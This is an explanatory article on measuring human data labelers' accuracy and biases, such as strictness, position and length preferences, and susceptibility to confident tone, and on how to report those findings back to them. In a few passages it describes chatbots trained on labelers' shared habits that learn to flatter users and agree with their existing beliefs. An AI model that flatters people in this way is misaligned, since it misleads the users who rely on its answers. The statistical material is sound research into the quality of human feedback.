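# Feeding back accuracy and bias measurements to human data labelers

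## Who labels data for AI developers and why their errors matter

Data labelers attach human judgments to material that developers use to train or test AI systems. They may mark the pedestrians in a street photograph, decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, pick the better of two replies, or write the reply that a good assistant should have given. Employers call these people annotators, raters, evaluators or AI trainers, and "labeler" covers them all. Red-teamers try different lines of questioning to make a model behave harmfully, so that the developer can find and fix the faults.

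Developers check this work, which gives them a record of how often each labeler errs and in which direction. Whether they show the labeler that record, and in what form, affects both the labeler and any model trained on the labels.

### The workforce in 2026

Nobody has a reliable count of labelers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, puts the number of labelers working on the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands". *Understanding the Labour Behind AI*, by the Oxford research project Fairwork, gives a figure in the millions, but that includes content moderators and warehouse staff.

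Crowd workers are independent contractors who pick short tasks from a website and earn a fee for each one the client accepts. Vendor staff work for an outsourcing company such as Telus or GlobalLogic, often from home and by the hour, on another company's search results or chatbot answers. The union surveyed 160 US data workers through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025, and their median wage was $15 an hour. Red-teamers, who try to make models fail, come from both groups. One former worker on Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, described tasks that allowed two hours to make a model fail and paid nothing if it didn't.

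AI companies have lately begun paying professionals to write exact criteria for good work in their own fields. They did so because ratings by general workers had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were still unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, has about 30,000 of them at work each week. OpenAI's Stagecraft project has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at $50 an hour or more, Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* reports. Pay varies widely even among experts. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the job board AITraining.jobs, showed work in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

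Some labelers still simply rate chatbot answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and criticize the replies, partly to make the model less prone to flattery. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Language models produce labels too, but the proportion is unknown, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models with human judgments.

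Much of the research on labelers took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). According to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Amazon launched it in late 2005 as a marketplace where clients, known as requesters, posted small jobs for approved workers, and more than 500,000 people had at one time signed up. Amazon's earlier notice of the closure, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, gave no reason beyond "an assessment". Krista Pawloski, who began working on the platform in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that Amazon had for years let competitors such as Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific take its market share.

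The older experiments are still valid after the closure, but they reflect particular conditions. Their participants were anonymous, often earned a few cents a task, and worked for requesters who could refuse payment at no risk to themselves. An hourly rater at a vendor, or a physician on an expert platform, may well react differently to the same message about errors. In experiments from the platform's last years, some of the errors attributed to people were probably made by AI. The Next Web cites a 2023 study in which up to 46 percent of the platform's workers were using AI to complete the jobs.

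### From developer to vendor to labeler

Developers often buy labels from other companies instead of hiring labelers themselves. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the research organization SOMO, found at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. GlobalLogic, which provides raters for Google products, employs some of them directly and in turn gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

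According to Lambert, a contract for comparisons of model answers usually begins with the developer and the vendor agreeing on a long document of instructions that includes priorities and corner cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a $500,000 contract. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

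A complaint about a bad batch therefore reaches the vendor first. The vendor's managers may turn it into a clearer instruction, a warning or a dismissal, which the labeler may hear from a reviewer who is also a contractor. The labeler may not know whose model she is working on. A former content marketer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya spent hours on each task for Mercor, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later told the group that it was over.

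Such short stays are common enough to affect feedback. A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads won and lost places on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. At that pace, a careful review of a labeler's errors can easily arrive after the labeler has left.

### Labels, guidelines and checks

A written guideline specifies which label fits which case. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot names two and warns about the gas they give off. If the guideline permits safety warnings and forbids production instructions, the correct harm label is "safe". A labeler who reacts to the mention of poison gas and marks the reply harmful has made a mistake that anyone can check against the guideline. If the reply had also discussed quantities and containers, the guideline might not settle which label is correct,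 and two careful labelers could disagree.

OpenAI had an outside firm label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, according to a Time magazine account quoted in FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023). A detector trained on those examples then served as a safety filter for ChatGPT.

A preference label records which of two or more answers is better. Suppose a user requests a cover letter. Answer A mentions the experience that the job advertisement lists as required, while answer B is longer and more polished but leaves it out. The labeler picks A, perhaps on a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better". An Outlier worker told Nieman Lab that she checks chatbots' cover letters for the required experience, grammar and tone, on projects that mostly pay $17 to $20 an hour. Lambert points out that the chosen answer doesn't have to be good,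 only better than the alternative on the screen.

Developers collect large numbers of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near certainty. Developers then use the reward model to score the chatbot's answers during training, and adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A labeler's judgments, good or bad, therefore affect many answers that no person ever reads.

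Developers and vendors check labelers by mixing gold questions into the work, which are items whose correct answer they already know. When nobody knows the correct answer, they measure agreement, the share of items on which two or more labelers give the same label. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two people who each randomly mark 95 percent of items as safe will agree on about 90 percent of all items. Researchers therefore often correct for the agreement expected by chance.

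*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, recommends that labelers pass a set of gold questions before they start and that someone monitor agreement as they work. It describes common practice as giving labelers a PDF of instructions, with no feedback and no chance to ask questions, and checking quality only after the data are collected.

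### Random mistakes and shared ones

Labelers get tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong button. These mistakes don't consistently favor one answer, so combining several people's labels removes many of them. Suppose three people label the same item as safe or harmful, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about one time in ten. With five people, it is wrong about one time in seventeen. Eckman and colleagues estimate that large projects typically buy about three labels per item, so some of these mistakes remain. This method also requires each labeler to be right more often than wrong.

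Now suppose that all three labelers are wrong on the same 20 percent of items because they misread the same clause of the guideline. The majority vote is also wrong on those items, and a hundred labelers with the same misreading would do no better. For ratings on a numerical scale, the expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, where b is the labelers' shared bias, σ² is the variance of their independent errors and n is the number of labelers. Hiring more labelers shrinks the second term but not the first.

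Random and shared errors also affect training differently, even when each item has only one label. Random flips make the reward model's scores noisier, so the developer needs more data to get the same result, but across thousands of comparisons they do not consistently favor any kind of answer. When labelers share a habit, the reward model learns the resulting pattern as though it were part of what makes an answer good.

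Lambert lists several preferences that pass easily into the finished model, including those for long answers, certain formatting, a strong opening, and agreement with what the user already believes. Developers can detect and reduce the effects of length and formatting fairly well during training. Flattery is harder to address because the criteria given to labelers often omit it. Measuring how often labelers agree doesn't help, since labelers who make the same mistake agree with each other.

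Labelers can share an error that comes entirely from the design of the task. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five designs of the same labeling task. Depending on the design, labelers marked between 27 and 34 percent of the material as hate speech, and between 52 and 59 percent as offensive. If the fault is in the screen they work on, telling individual labelers that they are too strict would be the wrong remedy.

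This suggests that a developer gains more from finding a bias that many labelers share than from correcting one labeler's occasional mistakes. One labeler's bias still matters when that person alone labels a large part of some category, as can happen when experts are scarce.

### What feedback can mean

People use "feedback" for three different things. One is information about a labeler's errors, such as "you marked 12 of 40 safe replies as harmful." Another is instruction, such as "treat a warning about dangerous mixtures as safe," which a labeler can follow without knowing anything about her own record. The third is a consequence for pay or access, such as a bonus, a suspension or removal from a project. Employers often combine these, and an experiment that does the same cannot show which one caused an improvement. If labelers become more accurate when they see their scores and could lose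 their jobs over them, the threat may account for the whole improvement.

Labelers often have their work checked without getting an explanation of their errors or training. Some of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's study had lost payment for a task without being told what was wrong with it. "How can you improve if you don't know that?" one of them asked. A Telus worker described weekly quality-control tasks but no training for the more complicated work.

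Reviewers are sometimes told to withhold feedback from labelers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a document for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. The document forbids reviewers to tell a person why they suspect the use of AI, on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them.

That rule stems from three fears. The first is gaming, in which labelers raise their measured scores without improving their labels, for instance by learning to spot the gold questions and taking care only over those. The second is anxiety, since labelers who watch their scores because their income depends on them may work worse or leave. The third is conformity, in which labelers change their labels towards what they expect others to say, against their own judgment. This raises the agreement figures while turning independent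 mistakes into shared ones.

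## How one labeler's accuracy and bias are measured

A developer needs good evidence that a labeler is too strict before telling her so. The raw data is a list of labels, each recorded with the item and the person who labeled it. Judging one labeler from this list takes some statistics, and statistical mistakes lead developers to warn people about faults they don't have.

### Accuracy on gold questions

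The simplest measure is the share of gold questions that a labeler answers correctly, taking the developer's own answers as right. Someone who gets 40 of 50 right scores 80 percent. She might have scored differently on another 50 questions, so the score is only an estimate of her general accuracy. Statisticians usually attach a 95 percent interval to such an estimate, which is a range that contains the true value in about 95 of 100 cases. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

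(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of questions, p is the share of correct answers and z is 1.96. For 40 of 50 it gives about 67 to 89 percent. The labeler could be wrong on one item in three or on one in nine.

Doubling the number of test questions narrows the range by less than half. For 80 right out of 100, the interval is about 71 to 87 percent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives 74 to 86 percent for the same score, which is too narrow. A margin of three points either way would take nearly 700 gold questions, probably more than many labelers see before their project ends.

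This matters most when a vendor sets a cutoff. Suppose a vendor warns everyone who scores below 75 percent on a test of 50 gold questions. A labeler whose true accuracy is 80 percent has about a 19 percent chance of a warning on each test. If her accuracy stays the same and the vendor repeats the test every month, she has a more than 90 percent chance of at least one warning within a year.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

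Even a precise accuracy figure leaves out the direction of the errors. Suppose three labelers, Ruth, Omar and Lena, each label 100 harmful items and 100 safe ones.

| Labeler | Harmful items marked harmful | Safe items marked safe | Accuracy | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 70 | 95 | 82.5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Omar | 95 | 70 | 82.5% | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Lena | 83 | 82 | 82.5% | 1.87 | −0.02 |

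Suppose two labelers, Ruth and Omar, review the same number of items. Ruth misses 30 harmful items and raises 5 false alarms, while Omar misses 5 and raises 30. Each makes 35 errors, so their accuracy is the same, and neither could tell from it what to change. Ruth also needs to know that she lets too much through, and Omar that he flags too much.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the two kinds of error separately, with one row for each true label and one column for each label the person gave. In Ruth's matrix, the row for harmful items contains 70 and 30, and the row for safe items contains 5 and 95. Dividing each row by its total gives her error profile, the rate at which she makes each kind of mistake. Her sensitivity is the share of harmful items she catches, and her specificity is the share of safe items she passes. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen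 and colleagues (2021) used these two numbers to describe the bias of individual labelers who judged Wikipedia comments.

The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which divides a judgment into two parts. An item strikes the labeler as more or less harmful, and she marks it harmful if the impression is strong enough to pass her threshold. Let H be the share of harmful items she marks harmful and F the share of safe items she marks harmful. Then

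d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is zero. A larger d′ means that she is better at telling harmful items from safe ones. A positive c means that she needs a stronger impression than a neutral judge would before she marks something harmful.

Ruth and Omar are equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones and differ only in their thresholds. If either moved to the midpoint, they would get about 86 percent of each kind right without learning anything new about harm. Lena's threshold is already at the midpoint, so telling her to be stricter or more lenient would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. She would gain more from worked examples of the cases she confuses.

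The calculation assumes that impressions of harmful and safe items follow bell curves of the same width, which may be wrong for a given task. The midpoint is not always the best threshold either, since a developer who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm may prefer Omar's labels as they are. The estimates also need enough items of each kind, and harmful ones are often scarce.

### Estimating errors without gold questions

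Gold questions take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to establish the answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed their method for medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things, but it can also be applied to labels.

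1. Guess the true label of each item from the share of labelers who chose each option.
2. Treat those guesses as provisional truth and work out a confusion matrix for every labeler.
3. Use the matrices to guess the true labels again, now giving more weight to labelers whose answers are informative.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let π_k be the share of all items whose true label is k, and let θ_j(k, l) be the probability that labeler j gives label l to an item whose true label is k. If y_ij is the label that person j gave to item i, the third step calculates

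P(true label of i is k) ∝ π_k × ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij).

The sign ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for every possible label and then scales the results to add up to 1. The second step uses these probabilities as fractions of a count. If an item is safe with probability 0.89 and a labeler marked it harmful, her label counts as 0.89 of a false alarm and 0.11 of a correct catch. Software for this is easy to find, for instance in the *crowdkit* library from the labeling company Toloka.

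The resulting label can differ from the majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, called harmful and safe here, in which 20 percent of items are harmful. Tom marks 75 percent of harmful items as harmful, but also 40 percent of safe ones. Ines marks 65 percent of harmful items and 30 percent of safe ones as harmful. Karl is more accurate, at 90 and 20 percent. If Tom and Ines mark an item as harmful and Karl marks it as safe, the figure for harmful is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the figure for safe is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Scaling the two figures to add up to 1 gives a probability of only 0.11 that the item is harmful, because most items are safe and Tom and Ines often mark safe items as harmful.

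The same arithmetic shows why bias and carelessness should be treated differently. Someone who marks 90 percent of items safe regardless of their content adds no information, so her labels cancel out of the calculation. But Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a labeler who is always wrong is exactly as informative as one who is always right, provided that there aren't too many such people. In *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010) built on this to separate workers' bias, which a requester can correct for, from their remaining error. A developer can therefore correct for a steady bias in the data without giving the labeler feedback. The case for feedback is stronger when the errors can't be corrected this way, as with random mistakes.

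The method works better for cleaning data than for telling labelers about their mistakes. It assumes that labelers make errors independently of each other, given the true label. If most of them misread the guideline in the same way, the method treats their shared answer as correct, and the few who understood the guideline would be warned about mistakes they didn't make.

It also does not account for how hard each item is, so a labeler who was given difficult items will look worse than a colleague who was given easy ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this by adding terms for an item's difficulty, how sharply it separates good labelers from poor ones, and how easily its answer can be guessed.

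The method also assumes that every item has one true label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested it on two sets of safety labels in which people often disagreed. In one set, where 123 labelers had judged nearly every item, the method still assigned more than 99 percent certainty to a single answer for 98 percent of the items. It estimated that labelers recognized only 50 to 61 percent of the truly safe items, compared with 78 to 83 percent of the unsafe ones. Kohli concludes that the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The test cannot prove this, because Kohli used the raw split of opinion as the standard of comparison. Still, a developer who sent out those error rates as feedback would be telling the whole workforce that they did little better than chance at recognizing safe replies.

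The estimates are also unstable when there are few labels per person. Liu and colleagues propose starting from the average bias of a new labeler's demographic group and adjusting it as her labels come in. Native English speakers marked 16.9 percent of comments as toxic, while non-native speakers marked 11.8 percent of the same comments. Starting from the group average may well improve the estimated labels, but that average is poorly suited to a personal message because it describes how other people label.

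Some developers combine the two approaches. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labeled videos for testing AI models, fixed the answers to its gold items and used each labeler's errors on them as the starting matrix, and the method then estimated the rest. The gold answers keep the estimates from depending only on the majority, at least where the gold items cover the kinds of mistakes that labelers make.

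### Separating severity from difficulty

Many labeling tasks ask for a score, such as 1 to 7 for helpfulness, and a labeler's average score is a tempting measure of how harsh she is. The trouble is that a low average can also come from poor material. Many-facet Rasch measurement separates the two, and language examiners have used it since Linacre set it out in 1989. It is an equation for the odds that a person gives a score of k and not k − 1:

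ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

Here θ_n is the quality of item n, δ_i is the difficulty of doing well on criterion i (accuracy might be harder than fluency), α_j is the severity of labeler j, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below it. All four are on the same log-odds scale, measured in logits. Fitting the equation to a set of ratings gives a severity for each labeler that accounts for which items she rated.

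Eckes used many-facet Rasch measurement to analyze the scores that 18 trained examiners gave to 307 essays in German (*Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, Council of Europe, 2009). Two of them, Raters 14 and 10, gave almost the same average score, 3.45 and 3.48. After adjustment for the essays each had received, Rater 14 was the third harshest of the group and Rater 10 one of the most lenient. Their averages on comparable essays would have been 3.15 and 3.94, a difference that a manager looking only at raw averages would have missed.

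Severity in that group ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. If an examiner of average severity were equally likely to award an essay either of two adjacent levels, the harshest examiner would choose the higher level about 8 percent of the time, and the most lenient about 90 percent. The harshest examiner's severity was estimated from only 60 ratings, so its standard error was as large as 0.30 logits, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 1.8 to 3.0.

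The essays also show why agreement is a poor guide to severity. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, the second-highest agreement rate among 14 pairs. They agreed largely because they were the two harshest raters in the group. Rater 13 agreed with Rater 03 on only 5 of 21 essays, and Rater 03 gave the higher level on the other 16. A supervisor who saw only the agreement figures might send Raters 13 and 03 for retraining but not Rater 16.

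Differences of this kind are common even among professionals. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, an earlier study of the same examination, Eckes (2005) found a similar range of severity among 29 writing examiners. All were experienced teachers with specific training, and they applied their own standards fairly consistently. Eckes cites Hoyt and Kerns's analysis of 79 studies, which attributed 37 percent of the variation in ratings to the raters. The figure was 49 percent where raters had to infer the quality they were rating, which is closer to what labelers do when they judge whether a reply is helpful.

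The model allows labelers to differ from one another but requires each one to be consistent. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) says that two people with very different severities should give different answers about the same hateful comment. Each labeler must still interpret the questions in a stable way, because otherwise one number cannot summarize how she labels.

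However, "severe" can mean opposite things. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the same equation for hate speech, with higher scores for more hateful comments. Because severity lowers scores, a severe labeler in that paper calls fewer comments hateful, which in ordinary speech would be lenient. A feedback message should avoid the word and state the behavior, for example "you marked fewer comments as hateful than others did on the same material."

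The method also requires a developer to give labelers overlapping work. If one group of labelers sees only batch 1 and another sees only batch 2, the developer can't tell whether a group is harsh or its batch is poor. In the German data, two examiners scored each essay, and an additional examiner scored two essays from every other examiner's workload to link the whole group. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five labelers per item, with plenty of overlap.

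Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the equation to ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had collected from 15 people. One labeler stood out as both harsh and reluctant to use the ends of the scale. Among the models that wrote the summaries, T5 had the highest raw average, but after adjustment for such labeler habits, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They had to fit the equation separately for each summarizer, which makes comparisons between summarizers less reliable. The finding about the one labeler is easier to trust because the pattern appeared with many of the summarizers.

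### Bias in choosing between answers

Preference labels have no true category to put in a confusion matrix. One common approach extends the reward-model formula by giving each labeler a reliability β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes β as multiplying the difference between the two answers' scores, so that the labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(s_A − s_B))). A labeler with β = 0 chooses at random. If answer A scores one point higher, a labeler with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time and one with β = 3 picks it 95 percent.

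A single β is a crude summary, because the same labeler may be reliable on recipes and unreliable on computer code. It also measures only how closely her choices follow the scores, so a developer needs separate tests to find out what else may be influencing them.

Some people tend to pick whichever answer appears first. A developer can test for this position bias by showing pairs of equally good answers in random order, since an unbiased labeler should choose the first about half the time. If a labeler chooses it 62 times in 100, the result meets the usual 5 percent threshold for bias, because an unbiased labeler would end up at least that far from 50, in either direction, only 2.1 percent of the time. But if the developer tests 200 unbiased labelers this way, about four of them (200 × 0.021) will deviate that far by chance and be wrongly told they are biased.

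Raising the threshold to 69 first choices in 100 would make even one such false flag among the 200 unlikely. It would also miss most real cases, since a labeler who truly picks the first answer 62 percent of the time would reach 69 only about one time in ten. It is better to treat the first result as a reason to test the flagged people again on 100 new pairs. An unbiased labeler would deviate that far in the same direction again about one time in a hundred.

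Percentile rules flag a fixed share of labelers, even when all of them are excellent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging labelers below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th on each measure, which means ten flags per measure in a group of 200. A supervisor can use these flags to decide whose work to read first, but they are not evidence of a fault.

Finding equally good answers takes care. *EduBench* (2025) describes a test in which language models judged pairs of identical answers, and one model chose the first answer three to seven times as often as the second. A person would soon notice that the answers were the same, so it is more practical to show a labeler a real pair twice, some time apart, with the order reversed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports such a test on twelve language models that judge answers. On average, they picked the first position both times in 15 percent of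 comparisons and the second position both times in 4.2 percent. They kept the same verdict in only 64.8 percent, so much of their inconsistency did not come from a preference for one position. A human labeler who changes her mind in both directions is unsure or inattentive, and a warning about position would not help her.

Counting how often a labeler picks the first answer in ordinary work is less informative. In the persuasion task of *PerSo* (2026), the correct answer was in second position for most of the items that people saw, so a careful labeler would have looked biased towards the second answer. Group averages can also hide individual bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people, taken together, chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random. That would also happen if half of them favored the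 first answer and half the second.

**Length.** People chose the longer answer in 60.2 percent of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*. This doesn't establish a bias, since longer answers often contain more useful material. The developer needs to know whether a labeler prefers length beyond what it adds. One way is to compare her with other people on the same pairs, though this will miss a preference that they all share. Another is to pad a good answer with repetition and see whether she prefers the padded version. A developer with enough data can also add terms for position and length to the preference formula and estimate them for each person:

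log-odds of choosing the first answer = β(s₁ − s₂) + γ + λ(L₁ − L₂).

Here L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two answers, γ is her bias towards the answer in the first position, and λ is her preference for longer answers. The scores s₁ and s₂ should come from experts or some other independent source. If they come from a reward model trained on the labels of people who like long answers, the scores will already contain that bias, and the estimate of λ will be too small.

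In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied whether a confident tone conceals errors. They had language models answer the same requests cautiously, normally or assertively, without telling the crowd workers about the instruction. The workers marked each answer for factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The workers marked errors less often than the researchers did, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for normal ones and 22 for assertive ones.

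The researchers used their own labels as the standard, and they acknowledge that these are not strictly unbiased. The gap was also measured across a group of workers, so it cannot show which of them are most easily swayed. To find that out, a developer could plant the same factual error in a confident answer and a hesitant one and compare how often each labeler catches it. Ordinary attention checks would not reveal the problem. In another experiment by Hosking and colleagues, workers recognized the worse answer more than 97 percent of the time when it had been written for a different request. Passing such a check shows that a labeler is reading the answers, but it is only weak evidence that she verifies facts.

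### Why low scorers improve without feedback

When a vendor tests its labelers, gives feedback to those with the worst scores and tests them again, their scores will probably rise even if the feedback has no effect. Some of them were unlucky on the first test and are unlikely to be as unlucky on the second. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Its size is easy to estimate. If μ is the average accuracy of the group and x is a labeler's first score, her expected second score is

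μ + r(x − μ), with r = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²),

where σ_T² is the variance of true accuracy between labelers and σ_E² is the variance due to the luck of the questions. Take a group with an average accuracy of 80 percent, true differences with a standard deviation of 5 points and a test of 50 gold questions. Luck then has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and r is 0.44. A labeler who scores 68 percent should score about 75 percent next time, a gain of nearly seven points without a word of feedback. With 200 questions, the gain would still be about three points.

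The best labelers' scores also regress toward the mean, so someone who scores 92 percent should drop to about 85 percent. A manager who criticizes low scorers and praises high scorers will therefore see the low scorers improve and the high scorers decline, and may conclude that criticism works and praise does harm.

The formula also gives a better figure to include in the feedback. If the labeler who scored 68 percent is typical of this group, the best estimate of her true accuracy is about 75 percent, so telling her 68 percent overstates the problem. To learn whether the feedback itself improves low scorers' work, the developer has to divide them at random, send feedback to only one half, and compare the two halves on the next test.

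## When disagreement is not an error, and how feedback produces conformity

An error rate compares a labeler's answers with a standard, which may be the developer's own answers, an expert's or the majority's. The calculation is the same whichever standard is used, but the developer needs a reason to treat the standard's answer as correct before telling a labeler she is wrong.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

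*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking for labels. In prescriptive labeling, labelers apply a belief the developer has written into a guideline, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs prescriptive labels when it trains a filter to enforce its content policy. In descriptive labeling, labelers give their own opinions, and the developer records how those opinions vary.

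When labelers disagree in prescriptive work, either someone has contradicted the guideline (a rule error) or the guideline leaves the matter open (a judgment difference). Only a rule error is the labeler's mistake.

In descriptive work, which asks labelers for their own opinions, a labeler can still misread a post or click the wrong button, and the developer can tell her so. But a strict rating isn't an error if it reflects her opinion. Röttger and colleagues point out that agreement figures for such work measure at best how subjective the task is, not how well anyone performs it.

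They also ran an experiment in which 60 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. A third said whether they personally felt that each post was hateful. Another third judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. The rest answered the same question as the second group with only a short definition. Average agreement was 74 percent for personal opinions, 94 percent with detailed guidelines and 72.5 percent with the short definition. After correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

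The short definition therefore did not increase agreement, and people seem to have relied on their own views. A developer who gives labelers a one-line definition and then marks them down for disagreeing penalizes them for breaking a rule that nobody wrote. The experiment measured only agreement, though, so the people with detailed guidelines could have misread some of them in the same way.

### What the labels are for

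Many projects never state whose standard labelers should apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that labelers can have when they judge a model's answers, and each role permits different feedback.

In the role Coyne calls extension, labelers answer as the developer would. The developer may then overrule them and show them its own answers and reasons. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time, as they generally did.

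Labelers serve as evidence when the developer uses their answers to find something out. If the question is factual, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, a labeler can be wrong, and agreement is a useful sign of accuracy. But to correct her, the developer has to show her a reference work or some other proof, not just its own opinion. If the developer wants to learn what a community finds offensive, each sincere answer is a piece of data, and Coyne advises against checking it with either gold questions or agreement scores. Feedback should then cover only whether the labeler understood the question and paid attention. A labeler asked to predict what most people would say can still be wrong, because a representative survey could contradict her.

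When labelers act as an authority, a representative group of them has the right to decide, much like a small legislature. Coyne suggests this role for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election or decline to answer. Telling such a group how far it departs from the developer's view would undermine the independence that gives its decision any weight.

Coyne uses "self-defeat" to describe a project that works against its own purpose, for example by recruiting people to represent community standards and then removing those who disagree with the designers. Researchers at Anthropic avoided this in 2022 by letting workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and not filtering workers by agreement. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' independent judgment,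 though it may have been necessary in practice.

A single chatbot reply can involve several of these roles. The developer may decide what tone it wants, a pharmacist may know whether the dose is right, and members of a community can say whether a joke offends them. Coyne recommends collecting these judgments separately, which would also let the developer correct a labeler on the dose without implying that she was wrong about the joke.

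### Careful people who disagree about safety

Experts disagree even when they have the same instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight criteria. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences. Their reliability, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40.

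The worst figure was for how clearly the chatbot stated its own limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5. Of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A scored 4, C scored 163 a 2. In an interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A supervisor who saw only the scores might have suspected C of choosing the same score without thinking.

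The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to coherent clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile. That seems right about the psychiatrists' beliefs but too strong about their labels. One more sentence in the scoring guide could have specified whether an answer must disclose that it came from an AI, and A and C could both have applied that rule without agreeing that it was wise. Without that sentence, the developer could not fairly tell C that 332 scores were wrong.

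Google researchers collected similar evidence from ordinary labelers. For part of *DICES Dataset* by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers removed 19 of them for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. According to Jafari and colleagues, demographic factors systematically predicted the disagreement in this dataset.

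This kind of screening is based on how people work, not what they think, so it can remove careless labelers without removing dissenters. But someone who clicks at random at a normal speed would pass, and someone as strict as psychiatrist C might come close to failing.

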